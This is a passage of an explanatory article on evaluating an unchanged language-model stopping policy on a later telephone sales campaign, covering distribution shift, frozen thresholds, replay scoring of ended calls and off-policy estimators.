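# Testing an unchanged language-model decision policy on a later campaign

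## What is tested when an unchanged policy meets a later campaign?

A decision policy is a rule that maps the observations so far to an action. A language model can serve as one by taking in text and outputting a decision instead of a reply. Firms can train such a policy on the records of a campaign, a bounded period of operation with its own customers, offer, script and staff. They will mostly want to use it on the next campaign, where all four may differ. One way to test whether it still works is to apply it unchanged to the later campaign's cases. The meaning of the result depends on what changed between the two campaigns, and several things tend to change at once.

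In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) tested an unchanged policy on a later telephone sales campaign. Salespeople at a large European telecommunications firm called existing mobile subscribers and offered to switch their electricity provider. In one month, 79 salespeople made 11,627 of these calls. About 5.5% ended in a sale, and the failed calls took up 82% of the total phone time. The researchers trained a language model, which they call a stopping agent, to decide when to give up on a call. They then applied it without retraining to a second campaign six months later. They estimated that it would raise sales by 16% in that campaign, compared with 37% on calls from the first.

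### A policy has to decide when to act

Thirty seconds into one sales call, the customer has said "dígame" ("tell me") and asked who is speaking. The salesperson can carry on, or hang up and dial the next number. They face the same choice at 60 and 90 seconds, each time with more of the conversation to judge from.

In the formal version of this problem the state is the verbatim transcript up to that moment, and the action is either to wait or to quit. The reward puts a price on the consequences. A sale counts as 1, and the policy collects it only if it never quit the call. Waiting costs whatever the same time would have earned on other calls:

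cost of waiting = (time until the next decision ÷ average call duration) × success rate

When calls average 195 seconds and 5.5% of them succeed, half a minute of calling produces about 0.0085 sales on average (30/195 × 0.055). If this customer has a one in a thousand chance of buying, spending another half minute on the call loses more expected sales than it can gain. If the chance is one in ten, it is probably better to listen until the next decision point and choose again.

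Manzoor and colleagues also built a predictor by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (training it further on the firm's own calls) to estimate from the first 60 seconds whether a call would fail. Its AUC on reserved calls was 94%, which means that if one failed and one successful call were picked at random, it would rate the failed one riskier about 94 times in 100. But the predictor doesn't decide whether to hang up. Even when the risk of failure at 60 seconds is 90%, that decision also depends on the cost of time, the value of a sale and how informative the next half minute is likely to be.

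Turning a model into a policy adds components, such as decision thresholds, that may not suit a later campaign. The stopping agent learned from decisions that the researchers worked out in hindsight, which were to quit failed calls at the first opportunity and stay in successful ones to the end. It outputs a probability of quitting, and a separate threshold for each decision point converts that probability into a decision to quit or wait. On a later campaign, the model might rank calls just as well but still hang up on too many buyers because a threshold that suited the first campaign is wrong for the second. AUC would not detect this because it depends only on the ranking, so a test of a policy has to add up the losses and savings from its actions.

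### Reserved calls and later calls

The usual first test uses a random split. The researchers randomly divided the first campaign's calls into 5,690 for training, 3,499 for setting the thresholds and 2,438 for the final test, with the same share of sales in each. The agent had not seen the test calls, so a good score on them shows that it did more than memorise. But the test calls came from the same month, offer and pool of salespeople as the training calls.

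Testing on a random split relies on the assumption that old and new cases are independent draws from one distribution. If they are, the average error on reserved cases is an unbiased estimate of future error. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early case where this assumption failed. In a handwriting-recognition competition run by the US standards agency NIST, census workers wrote the training data and high-school students wrote the official test. Systems with under 1% error on reserved samples from the training distribution did substantially worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later built the MNIST data set by mixing both groups of writers into the training and test sets, which restored the assumption but removed the difference between training and test writers that the competition had exposed.

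Later data is not always harder, though. When Thomas and colleagues scored two fixed GPT-5.6 models on material grouped by year, scores for more recent years fell on a citation-prediction task but rose on questions about news articles. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks, compared a random split with a test on the nearest later data. For one starting point, three models scored about 0.014 AUC higher on the random split; for another, the difference was within 0.001 of zero. So there is no standard discount to apply to a held-out score, and the later test is still necessary. The held-out score remains useful as a baseline for measuring later decline. *Drift Happens* (2026), which tracks how neural networks' performance changes over time, reserves 30% of each period's data for this purpose.

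A later date does not guarantee new people either. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) attributes part of the high scores from random splits to users and groups that appear in both training and test data. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, found similar overlap in data split by date, with 95% of hard drives and 75% of mortgage loans appearing on both sides. Under this split, models scored about 0.04 AUC higher when their training data included earlier records of the drives or loans being tested.

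In the sales study, 31 of the second campaign's 153 salespeople had already worked on the first, so the model may already have been exposed to their habits of speech. The calls of the other 122 are the better test of how the policy would do with entirely new staff. If the firm expects about a fifth of its salespeople to return each time, the full set of calls is closer to the conditions of use. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and that no single choice is right for every purpose.

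### Covariate, conditional and label shift

Let X be the transcript at the moment of decision and Y whether the call ends in a sale. Their joint distribution factorises as

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

that is, how often each kind of transcript occurs, times the chance of a sale given that transcript. One can equally write P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y), starting from the overall share of sales. Distribution shift is any difference in P(X,Y) between the training data and the data met later. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, and Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, sort its main forms by which factor moves.

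- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays. The later campaign rings people at work, so more calls open with "I can't talk now". Anyone who says it is as likely to buy as such a person was before.
- Conditional shift, which much of the literature calls concept shift or concept drift: P(Y|X) changes. Customers ask "how much would I save?" as often as ever, but a rival has cut its prices and fewer of them go on to sign.
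- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays. Fewer people on the list want a new electricity provider, while buyers still sound like buyers and the rest still sound like the rest.

The terminology is inconsistent. González and colleagues count seven other names for what they call prior probability shift, including "label shift". The categories also overlap, since label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too. Between the two sales campaigns, the success rate fell from 5.5% to 4.9%. If that drop were pure label shift, then by Bayes' rule the odds of a sale would fall by the same factor for every transcript, and a transcript that had a 10% chance of a sale in the earlier campaign would have about a 9% chance in the later one. The ranking of calls would not change, but a threshold chosen for the earlier success rate would be slightly off.

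Covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that neither is enough alone and studies a form that combines them. Real data seem to support this criticism. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent kind. Tables of personal attributes differ greatly from transcripts, so this result is only a reason to suspect that such changes matter for transcripts too. Conditional shift is also the hardest to notice, because detecting a change in P(Y|X) takes labelled data, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out. A firm can compare this month's transcripts with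 last year's without knowing any outcomes.

### Customers, conversations and staff

A manager would say that the customers, conversations and salespeople differ between campaigns. These differences do not correspond one to one with the factors above.

The second sales campaign went to subscribers of a lower-cost sub-brand. These customers may ask about price sooner, while a given question about price is as likely to lead to a sale as before, which is covariate shift. They may ask in the same words but then shop around, so that the same words lead to fewer sales, which is conditional shift. Fewer of them may also want to switch at all. Knowing only that the customers are different doesn't tell us which of these changes occurred, or whether they all did.

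Changes in conversation content can also affect either P(X) or P(Y|X). A new opening line in the script changes P(X) by adding phrases that were rare or absent in training, while a worse tariff offered with the same script changes P(Y|X). In the sales study, the offer was similar in both campaigns, and the researchers expected the content to differ mainly because the customers and salespeople did. Differences in content would then be partly a result of those two changes, so they can't be counted as a separate cause.

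Staff are the most difficult case. In the first campaign, the salespeople's success rates ranged from zero to 16.9%. Chance explains some of that spread, since at least one person made only one call. Better customer lists are unlikely to explain the rest, because the firm assigned leads at random. A skilled salesperson changes the transcript by asking different questions and getting different answers. The same salesperson is also more likely to close a sale from a given transcript, because of their tone of voice, which the text leaves out, and what happens in the minutes that follow.

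Write U for the salesperson's skill. Then

P(Y|X) = sum over u of P(Y|X,u) × P(u|X)

Suppose, as an invented example, that after a certain 60-second opening, skilled salespeople close 20% of calls and novices close 5%. If skilled staff make half of the calls with that opening, the chance of a sale given the opening, P(Y|X), is 12.5%. If the later campaign has more novices and skilled staff make only a fifth of those calls, P(Y|X) falls to 8%, even though the words of the opening are the same and no salesperson has got worse.

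Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call this confounder drift, in which the distribution of a background variable U that influences both X and Y changes, while the process that produces Y from all its causes stays the same. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, show that such a change can produce covariate, label and conditional shift simultaneously. P(X,Y|U) stays constant, but that is of little use without measurements of U. The sales firm records who made each call, which helps with the 31 returning salespeople, but the 122 newcomers have no first-campaign records for comparison.

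A language model that sees only the transcript cannot observe U directly either. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, warn about such variables, for example attributes of a text's writers. A correction that accounts only for differences visible in the text can leave a performance estimate too optimistic. Reweighting the first campaign's calls until their transcripts resemble the second's would therefore not reproduce the effect of new staff. Methods that divide a performance change into parts have the same limitation.

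### What "without retraining" has to freeze

All of this assumes that the policy did not change. A policy is frozen when its weights, prompt, decision thresholds and surrounding software all stay the same. For the stopping agent, that means at least the following.

- The weights, including the version of the underlying model. Manzoor and colleagues started from a dated checkpoint, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which identifies the model more precisely than the name "GPT-4.1" does.
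- The prompt around the transcript. They found that its exact wording hardly mattered after fine-tuning, but leaving it alone costs nothing.
- The thresholds, and the moments (30, 60 and 90 seconds) at which they apply.
- The transcription. A speech-to-text system based on OpenAI's Whisper model produced the first campaign's text. An upgrade that dropped fewer words would change X although nobody on the phone had spoken differently.

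Thresholds are the easiest part of the policy to change by accident, because adjusting them hardly feels like training. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) treats calibrating them on the final test data as a form of data snooping, because it uses information that would not have been available before deployment. In the sales case, choosing the best thresholds for the second campaign would require knowing which of its calls ended in a sale.

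A firm may well prefer to re-tune the thresholds after a few weeks of fresh calls, or to fine-tune the weights again. It could also update the model continually, as in what Michel calls "dynamic evaluation", where a language model continues to train while it is being tested. These can be good ways to run a call centre, but a test of any of them measures the updating procedure together with the fresh data. A good result would not show that the original policy still worked.

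Freezing the policy also preserves settings that a manager might want to revise, such as the value of time, which was calculated from the first campaign's figures. With the second campaign's success rate and average duration (4.9% and 196 seconds), half a minute is worth 0.0075 of a sale instead of 0.0085. This difference alone makes a policy that keeps the old value a little too quick to hang up.

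Suppose the customer who said "dígame" belongs to the second campaign, and the frozen agent quits at 30 seconds. Adding up the time saved and the sales lost over all 8,334 calls shows how well the policy did. The total doesn't explain why the result differs from the first campaign's, because customers and staff changed together and the way of measuring may have changed too. Even a precise result for the second campaign would not settle what we can infer about a third.

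## What did the sales-call study find on its second campaign?

Salespeople on the second campaign made 405 sales in 454 hours of calls. The frozen agent, using all three of its decision points, would have lost 130 of those sales by ending calls early and freed 217 hours. Manzoor and colleagues estimated that salespeople could have made another 193 sales in the freed time, for a net gain of 63 sales, or 16%.

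The researchers applied the agent to transcripts of finished calls, and no salesperson used it in either campaign. Ascarza (2026) points out in *Agentic AI for Frontline Decision-Making* that because the agent can only cut a call short, the records show exactly how much time each decision to end a call would have saved and whether it would have lost a sale. The 193 extra sales, however, are a projection.

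The paper dates from November 2025. Ascarza's slides from April 2026 give the same main results, and Netzer (2026) lists the paper as under review in a CV updated that June. The researchers acknowledge financial support from OpenAI, whose model they fine-tuned.

### The recorded calls

All calls in the first campaign were first contacts. A call counted as a success if the customer confirmed an energy contract. Salespeople earned base pay plus a bonus and followed a standard script, but could depart from it when needed. Failed calls lasted 169 seconds on average and successful ones 630, since closing a sale takes time.

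The shortest call lasted exactly 60 seconds, which suggests that shorter calls were left out of the data. Manzoor and colleagues report that salespeople quit no calls at 30 seconds, and take this as a sign of hesitation. Their agent would have quit about two-thirds of the reserved calls at that point. But if the data contain no calls under a minute, they can't contain any that a salesperson ended at 30 seconds. In live use the agent would also have to handle very short calls, which it wasn't trained on.

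The failure predictor gives better evidence that salespeople stay on calls too long. When the researchers ranked the reserved calls by predicted risk at 60 seconds, every call in the riskiest 60% failed. Salespeople spent 55 hours on these calls, about 2.3 minutes each. The researchers write in their introduction that quitting these calls after one minute could have saved 55 hours. The actual saving would be nearer 31 hours, because the first minutes of the roughly 1,460 calls add up to 24 hours.

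### Working out the best decision in hindsight

The stopping agent learned by imitating an expert's decisions. The firm's salespeople were not good enough to imitate, so the researchers used hindsight to construct an expert. For each finished call, they calculated the total reward from quitting at each possible moment and recorded the best choice.

Ascarza's slides work through a version with two decision points, at 60 and 90 seconds. Let c be the cost of waiting one second and b the benefit of a sale. For a call that ends in a sale L seconds after the 90-second mark, the possible rewards are:

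- quit at 60 seconds: −60c
- wait at 60 seconds and quit at 90: −90c
- never quit: b − (L + 90)c

If the call fails, b disappears from the last line and quitting at 60 seconds is always best. If it succeeds, the best choice depends on how long the call lasts. At the study's prices, one sale pays for about 3,545 seconds of calling (195/0.055), or 59 minutes. The longest successful call lasted 3,094 seconds, so staying was worthwhile in every successful call.

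The calculation is possible because waiting doesn't change the conversation, so if the agent waits at 60 seconds, the recording shows what happens next. An agent that told salespeople what to say would change the conversation, and no recording would show how the customer would have answered.

If the training data contained only the best decisions, a failed call would supply one example, "quit at the first opportunity", and nothing about what to do if the agent had wrongly waited. The researchers therefore added the later moments of such calls, also labeled "quit". They borrowed this idea from early work on self-driving vehicles, in which a model had to learn how to get back on the road after leaving it.

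With these additions, the answer is always "quit" for a failed call and "wait" for a successful one, so it depends only on the call's outcome. The paper does not state this, but it follows from the study's prices. A much higher cost of time could have made "quit" the right answer for some long successful calls, but the cost the researchers used was too low for that. The model's probability of quitting should therefore be close to an estimate of the probability that the call will fail, and the cost of time affects the agent's behaviour mainly through the thresholds.

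### Fine-tuning the model and setting the thresholds

For training, the researchers wrapped each partial transcript in a Spanish prompt that asks whether to abandon the conversation now or wait. The correct reply is one of two words. Fine-tuning adjusted GPT-4.1 to minimise the average of

−log π(a|s)

where s is the transcript so far, a is the best action in hindsight and π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to that action. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. At 0.1 it is about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive.

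Manzoor and colleagues trained the policy by imitation. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, is the more obvious choice, but they avoided it because it tends to be unstable and costly with large models. Its usual methods for language models also assume that the model's own words determine what happens next, whereas on a sales call that depends on the customer and the salesperson. Imitation can also be done through a commercial fine-tuning service. Training and running the agent cost $150 in total.

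The training calls taught the model its probabilities. The researchers then used a separate validation set to choose the thresholds, working backwards from the last decision point:

1. At 90 seconds, calculate what each call would earn if the agent quit and what it would earn if the agent stayed to the end. Choose the threshold that gives the highest average reward.
2. At 60 seconds, do the same, but now the reward for waiting is whatever the 90-second threshold leads to.
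3. At 30 seconds, repeat this with both later thresholds fixed.

With 100 candidate values at each of three decision points, the backward method takes 300 trials, while testing every combination would take a million.

The method does not guarantee the best combination of thresholds, though. It chooses the 90-second threshold using all the validation calls, including many that the agent would already have quit at 30 or 60 seconds. The calls that reach 90 seconds are more promising, and a different threshold might suit them better. The validation set also contains only about 190 sales (5.5% of 3,499), so a few unusual buyers could move a threshold. The thresholds also depend on the first campaign's success rate, its call lengths and the way its customers talked, and the agent used them unchanged in the second campaign.

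### Results on the first campaign's reserved calls

The reserved calls lasted 128 hours in total and produced 132 sales. The researchers first tested an agent that could quit at 60 or 90 seconds. It would have quit about three-quarters of the calls at 60 seconds, saving 46 hours and losing 4 sales. The time saved ranged from about 1% to 72% of a salesperson's call time.

To combine hours and sales in one number, the study assumes that salespeople use the freed time for new calls with the same average duration and success rate:

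expected sales = sales kept + (time saved ÷ average call duration) × success rate

On this assumption, the 46 hours would produce about 47 sales. Adding the 128 sales kept gives 175, which is 33% more than 132. The researchers write in the introduction that 130 sales were kept, but only 128 fits the 4 lost sales and the total of 175.

The researchers then trained another agent with an extra decision point at 30 seconds. This three-point agent would have saved 69 hours and raised expected sales by 37%, to 181. It would have kept 110 of the 132 sales, of which 13 were made by the less successful salespeople and 97 by the more successful ones. Compared with the two-point agent, it would have lost 18 more sales but saved 23 more hours, enough time for about 24 sales, for a net gain of about six.

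The abstract combines results from these two agents when it describes a 54% cut in the time spent on failed calls "while preserving nearly all sales". The 54% cut came from the three-point agent, which lost one sale in six. Only the two-point agent preserved nearly all sales, and its time saving was 36%. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Power of AI Stopping Agents*, a summary for managers, repeats the 54% and 37% figures without mentioning the lost sales.

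The 54% is also a share of all call time, and the share saved on failed calls alone was probably a little larger. If the 22 calls that lost sales were of average length, cutting them short accounts for about 3.5 of the 69 hours saved. The other 65.5 hours are roughly 62% of the time spent on failed calls.

Several simpler policies did worse than the stopping agent on the same reserved calls. Hanging up after a fixed time, whatever the customer had said, produced fewer expected sales than the salespeople did at every time limit the researchers tried. Versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned to predict the outcome at 30, 60 or 90 seconds beat the salespeople but not the stopping agent. Using the three predictors in sequence still produced fewer expected sales than the agent did.

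Manzoor and colleagues attribute the agent's lead to training that maximises cumulative reward. The agent's training answers can't explain the lead, since they match the outcomes that the predictors learned from. The predictors' thresholds are a more likely reason. They were chosen to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the shares of successful and failed calls that a predictor gets right but doesn't account for how long calls take. The agent also learned from all three moments together, which may have helped.

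A reinforcement-learning method designed for stopping problems gained 4% at best. Two larger versions left the salespeople 6% and 9% worse off.

### Results on the second campaign

The researchers ran both agents, unchanged, on all 8,334 calls of the second campaign.

| Test | Agent | Sales kept | Hours saved | Expected sales gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First campaign, reserved calls | Two-point | 128 of 132 (97%) | 46 of 128 (36%) | 33% |
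| First campaign, reserved calls | Three-point | 110 of 132 (83%) | 69 of 128 (54%) | 37% |
| Second campaign | Two-point | 328 of 405 (81%) | 131 of 454 (29%) | 10% |
| Second campaign | Three-point | 275 of 405 (68%) | 217 of 454 (48%) | 16% |

The change in the two-point agent is more striking. It lost only 3% of sales on the reserved calls, so a manager might have chosen it as the cautious option. On the second campaign it lost 19%, more than the three-point agent had lost on the first.

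The three-point agent again did better than the other agent by the study's measure, although it lost nearly a third of the second campaign's sales. Its extra decision point lost 53 more sales but freed 86 more hours, worth about 77 sales. The net benefit of roughly 24 sales is 6% of the campaign's total, slightly more than the same decision point added on the first campaign.

The researchers also built a three-point agent from Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and tested it on the first campaign's reserved calls. It kept 65% of sales, saved 51% of the time and gained 16%. The GPT-4.1 agent had almost the same results on the second campaign (68%, 48% and 16%), so moving to the new campaign reduced its gain by about as much as replacing GPT-4.1 with a far smaller model would have on the first.

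The researchers valued the freed time at the second campaign's lower success rate. The published totals can be reproduced only with that rate. At the first campaign's rate, the three-point agent's 217 hours would have been worth about 220 sales instead of 193, and its gain would have been 22%.

### How much of the fall comes from lost sales

The study's formula for expected sales reduces to something simpler. Suppose a campaign has N calls, S sales and H hours of call time, and the agent keeps K of the sales and frees F hours. The average call duration is H/N and the success rate is S/N, so

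expected sales = K + F ÷ (H/N) × (S/N) = K + S × F/H

Dividing by the actual sales S and subtracting 1 gives the gain:

expected sales gain = K/S + F/H − 1

In words, the gain is the share of sales kept plus the share of time saved, minus 1. The paper does not state this identity, but it reproduces all four published results:

- two-point agent, reserved calls: 97.0% + 35.9% − 100% = 32.9% (published as 33%)
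- three-point agent, reserved calls: 83.3% + 53.9% − 100% = 37.2% (37%)
- two-point agent, second campaign: 81.0% + 28.9% − 100% = 9.8% (10%)
- three-point agent, second campaign: 67.9% + 47.8% − 100% = 15.7% (16%)

Because the gain is a sum, its fall can be split into parts. The two-point agent's gain fell by 23.1 percentage points, 16.0 from lost sales and 7.1 from smaller time savings. The three-point agent's gain fell by 21.5 points, 15.4 from lost sales and 6.1 from smaller time savings. In both cases, lost sales account for about 70% of the fall. This split is also calculated from the published totals and does not appear in the paper.

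The two parts partly overlap. Successful calls are long, so hanging up on a buyer frees about ten minutes, which the formula counts as time saved. The agents hung up on more buyers in the second campaign, and this hides part of the decline in the time they saved on failed calls. One can instead set those minutes against the lost sales, assuming those calls would have lasted as long as the first campaign's average successful call. Lost sales then still explain most of the fall, roughly 60% for either agent.

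Both shares fell, meaning the agents lost more sales and freed less time, probably because they were worse at telling failing calls from promising ones. If they had simply been too eager to quit, they would have lost more sales but freed more time, and if they had been too patient, they would have done the reverse. Other explanations are possible, including a threshold that was too strict at one decision point and too lax at another, which could explain part of the decline. Failed calls may also have been shorter in the second campaign, leaving less time to save, but this is hard to check because the study gives only the overall average call duration for that campaign.

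Chance aside, label shift alone can't explain the fall in the share of sales kept. That share is the probability that the agent stays on a call, given that the call would end in a sale. For a frozen agent, it depends only on how successful calls sound, or P(X|Y), which label shift leaves unchanged. If fewer people had wanted a new electricity provider but buyers had sounded the same as before, the two-point agent would still have kept about 97% of the sales. It kept 81%, so the successful calls must have differed from earlier ones.

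The identity also implies a different answer from the study's about which salespeople the agent helps most. Manzoor and colleagues divided the reserved calls by whether the salesperson's success rate was above or below the median. They report that the three-point agent raised expected sales by 56% for the less successful group and 22% for the more successful one, and suggest that it may narrow the gap between salespeople. Knowing which group benefits more would be useful before a campaign with mostly new staff.

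| Group | Sales kept | Hours saved | Gain reported by Manzoor and colleagues | Gain from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less successful salespeople | 13 of 16 | 39 of 77 | 56% | 32% |
| More successful salespeople | 97 of 116 | 30 of 51 | 22% | 42% |

The order reverses because the researchers valued the freed time at success rates of 1.4% and 9.4%, but the groups' reported sales, hours and call lengths imply rates of about 0.9% and 14%. The researchers' figures may be averages over salespeople, which would give someone who made three calls as much weight as someone who made three hundred. If each group's freed hours are valued at its own sales per hour, the less successful salespeople do not gain more. That group made only 16 sales, so neither ordering deserves much confidence.

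The formula is conservative in one respect. It assumes that salespeople spend the freed hours calling without the agent. If they used it on those calls too, and never ran out of people to ring, the relevant measure would be the change in sales per hour:

share of sales kept ÷ (1 − share of time saved) − 1

By this measure, the three-point agent gains 81% on the reserved calls and 30% on the second campaign. The two-point agent gains 51% and 14%. These gains are all larger than the published ones, but the drop between the campaigns is also larger.

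### What the researchers concluded and what they left out

Manzoor and colleagues conclude that the agent's conversational patterns and thresholds "remain robust under (some) distribution shift". Later in the paper, they call the agent's performance "durable and robust to delayed retraining". Ascarza's slides present the result without the qualifier "some", under the heading "The Stopping Agent is Robust to Distribution Shift".

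The estimates support the word "robust" if it means that the frozen agent still beat the salespeople, but not if it means that the agent kept most of its advantage. The two-point agent kept less than a third of its original gain, and the three-point agent kept a little over two-fifths.

The claim about delayed retraining needs a comparison with an agent trained on second-campaign calls and tested on the same later cases, which the researchers did not make. If that agent had also gained 16%, the second campaign would have been harder, and the firm would have lost nothing by waiting six months to retrain. If it had gained 35%, the firm would have missed more than half of the available benefit by waiting. The published results are compatible with either outcome.

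The researchers also write that the second campaign allows them "to isolate the effect of distribution shift", because the customers and staff changed while the sales objective stayed the same. This claim is too strong, because the offer was similar but not necessarily identical, and competitors' prices or the firm's lists could have changed in the six months between campaigns. At most, the test measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the campaigns. The researchers are more careful about generalizing beyond this firm, noting that the evidence covers one company, one product category and one language.

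The paper reports no confidence intervals for the gains in either campaign. The two-point agent's 97% is based on 4 lost sales out of 132, so it would help to know how precise that baseline is. The paper also doesn't report how well the model ranked the second campaign's calls, which would show more directly whether the problem was in the model or in its thresholds. The second test includes none of the simpler policies, so it is unclear whether the stopping agent kept its lead over them.

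There are no separate results for returning and new salespeople, although the researchers could make this comparison without collecting any new data.

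## How can a policy be scored on conversations it did not control?

The stopping agent's 16% gain on the second campaign combines losses and savings measured from recorded calls with a projection of extra sales. The measurements and the projection can be wrong for different reasons.

### Scoring a policy that can only end calls

In an invented example, a call lasted 240 seconds and ended without a sale. The agent reads the first 30 seconds and waits, then reads the first 60 and quits. Because waiting leaves the conversation unchanged, the recording contains exactly what the agent would have read at each decision point. Quitting would have ended the call at 60 seconds, saving 180 seconds without losing a sale. If the call had instead run for 700 seconds and ended in a contract, quitting at the same point would have saved 640 seconds but lost the sale.

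Let L be the recorded length of a call, τ the moment at which the agent quits, and y the outcome (1 for a sale, 0 otherwise). For each call that the agent quits,

time saved = L − τ

sales lost = y

and for every other call both are zero. Adding these up over all the calls gives the totals for the campaign. No model of customer behaviour enters the sum, so there is no modelling error in it.

The totals are exact only for the calls on record, and another month of calls would give somewhat different ones. When the researchers worked out when salespeople quit, they allowed 10 seconds for goodbyes, but they don't mention deducting this time from the agent's savings. The two-point agent would have quit about 75% of the 2,438 reserved calls at the one-minute mark. Deducting 10 seconds for each of these calls would remove about 5 of the 46 hours saved and lower that agent's gain from 33% to about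 29%.

This kind of replay can score advice to end a call sooner than the salesperson did, but not advice to continue it longer. If a salesperson hung up at 70 seconds, the recording stops there, and nobody knows whether another minute would have produced a sale. This gap doesn't affect the agent's score, because the agent can't tell anyone to stay on the line. It may have affected what the agent learned, though. A call that a salesperson abandoned too early counted as a failure in training, so the agent may have learned some of the staff's mistakes.

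### Turning freed hours into sales

The projected extra sales rest on three assumptions: staff sell as they would without the agent, the new calls are of average quality, and there are enough people left to call. Manzoor and colleagues consider the assumption of average quality reasonable in high-volume sales, where prospects are plentiful. One can calculate how much worse than average the new calls could be before the agent did harm.

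The three-point agent frees 217 hours in the second campaign, enough for about 3,990 more calls at 196 seconds each. At least 3.3% of those calls must succeed to replace the 130 lost sales. The campaign's actual success rate was 4.9%, so the new calls could succeed up to a third less often than average before the agent reduced total sales.

On the first campaign's reserved calls, the same agent would have broken even at a success rate of 1.7%. The two-point agent's break-even rate rose from 0.5% to 3.2%. So the later result depends much more on the quality of the extra calls than the original result did.

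The supply of leads matters for the same reason. At the average success rate, replacing 130 sales takes about 2,680 additional conversations, which would increase the campaign's total by nearly a third. The sub-brand has a finite number of subscribers, and if the firm rang the most promising ones first, the rest will be less likely to buy. When leads are scarce, saving time mostly saves wages, and hanging up on a buyer wastes a lead that the firm can't replace. The researchers note that a firm in this position could change the reward to reflect labour costs instead.

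The formula also leaves out the time between conversations, which outbound callers spend dialling, waiting for people who don't answer and hearing instant refusals. Suppose this takes one minute per recorded conversation, a figure invented for illustration. The 217 hours would then produce about 3,050 new conversations and 148 sales, and the gain would fall from 16% to less than 5%.

This time may be considerable. The second campaign's 153 salespeople spent 454 hours on calls, or about three hours each for the whole month. The figure for the first campaign is eight hours. Unless the data are only a sample, staff must have spent most of their working time on something else, such as other campaigns or unanswered calls. If conversation time isn't what limits sales, freeing more of it will add fewer sales than the formula predicts.

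Using one average sales rate for all staff makes little difference to the estimate. On the first campaign's reserved calls, valuing the freed hours of the less and more successful salespeople at each group's own sales per hour gives about 76 extra sales in total, compared with 71 in the published estimate.

### How salespeople might react

The assumption about staff is the hardest to check, because the recordings show only how people behaved without the agent. Salespeople do behave differently when conditions change. Manzoor and colleagues found that calls near the end of a shift were 94 seconds shorter on average than earlier ones, and that staff shortened the most promising calls the most. The agent would also change working conditions. It would have cut the second campaign's average call from 196 seconds to 102, so a salesperson who used it all day would talk to nearly twice as many people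 per hour and hear far more refusals.

Some salespeople might come to rely on the agent, so that they stop listening for signs of disinterest and take its silence as a reason to carry on. The agent makes no decisions after 90 seconds, so the calls it lets through could last longer than they used to. A replay would miss this because it uses the original call lengths.

Other salespeople might work around the agent, because they earn a bonus and so have a reason to keep a call going if they believe in it. At 30 seconds, the agent is less likely to quit if the transcript contains phrases such as "soy yo" ("it's me"). Salespeople could learn to open by asking for the customer by name, which prompts that answer. More calls would then continue past the first decision point, even though the customers were no more interested in buying. The same words would now predict fewer sales, which would be a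 conditional shift caused by the policy itself. A frozen agent could therefore pass a replay test and still get worse after a few weeks of use.

The agent can also advise salespeople to end a call instead of ending it itself, and they can ignore the advice. If they followed a random half of it, the lost sales, the freed time and the gain would all halve. Real overrides would not be random, and salespeople with good judgement would avoid losing some of the 130 buyers. The study gives some reason to doubt their judgement, since a supplementary test found that 80% of salespeople misjudged which calls were riskier. That test assumes that selling only informs customers and doesn't persuade them.

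All of these reactions are conjecture, and the researchers leave the question to field experiments. Ascarza's slides describe a demonstration in which an agent makes decisions 15, 30 and 45 seconds into a call, using an automatic transcript. The demonstration suggests that the software can keep up with a conversation, but it gives no evidence about how people would use it.

Customers might also react. The firm is calling its own mobile subscribers, and some may resent being cut off after half a minute. Others may be glad, and the firm suggested that shorter calls to people with little interest could improve satisfaction. A count of energy contracts would not capture either effect.

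### Policies that choose the next words

Suppose the agent could also suggest what to say when a customer asks how much they would save. It could suggest quoting a typical figure or asking to see a recent bill. If the salesperson quoted a figure, the recording doesn't show how the customer would have replied to the question about the bill. Manzoor and colleagues point out that adding actions like these would require off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a policy would perform using data collected while someone else was making the decisions.

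The basic approach uses the calls on which staff happened to do what the new policy would have done. Let x be the transcript so far, a the action taken and r the outcome. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that staff take action a after transcript x, and π(a|x) the same probability for the new policy. The inverse-propensity estimator of the new policy's average outcome over n calls is

V(IPS) = (1/n) × sum over calls of [π(a|x) ÷ π₀(a|x)] × r

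In an invented example, 1,000 customers ask about savings. Staff quote a figure to 800 of them and ask the other 200 for a bill, and 16 of those 200 buy. The new policy always asks for a bill. Each of the 200 calls gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and the rest get zero. The new policy's estimated purchase rate is 5 × 16 ÷ 1,000, or 8%.

This works only if staff sometimes took each action the new policy might take, in the same situation, a condition called overlap. If staff had never asked for a bill, no weighting could estimate how well a policy that asks for one would do. The stopping agent's replay avoids this problem because hanging up ends the call and loses the sale, so no data is needed on what happens afterward.

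The transcript must also include whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. If staff asked for a bill only when the customer sounded friendly, the 8% partly reflects that friendliness. The firm would have to estimate π₀, because salespeople can't state the probability of what they say next.

A different approach, the direct method, fits a model q(x,a) that predicts the outcome of each action and averages its predictions. It needs no weights, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

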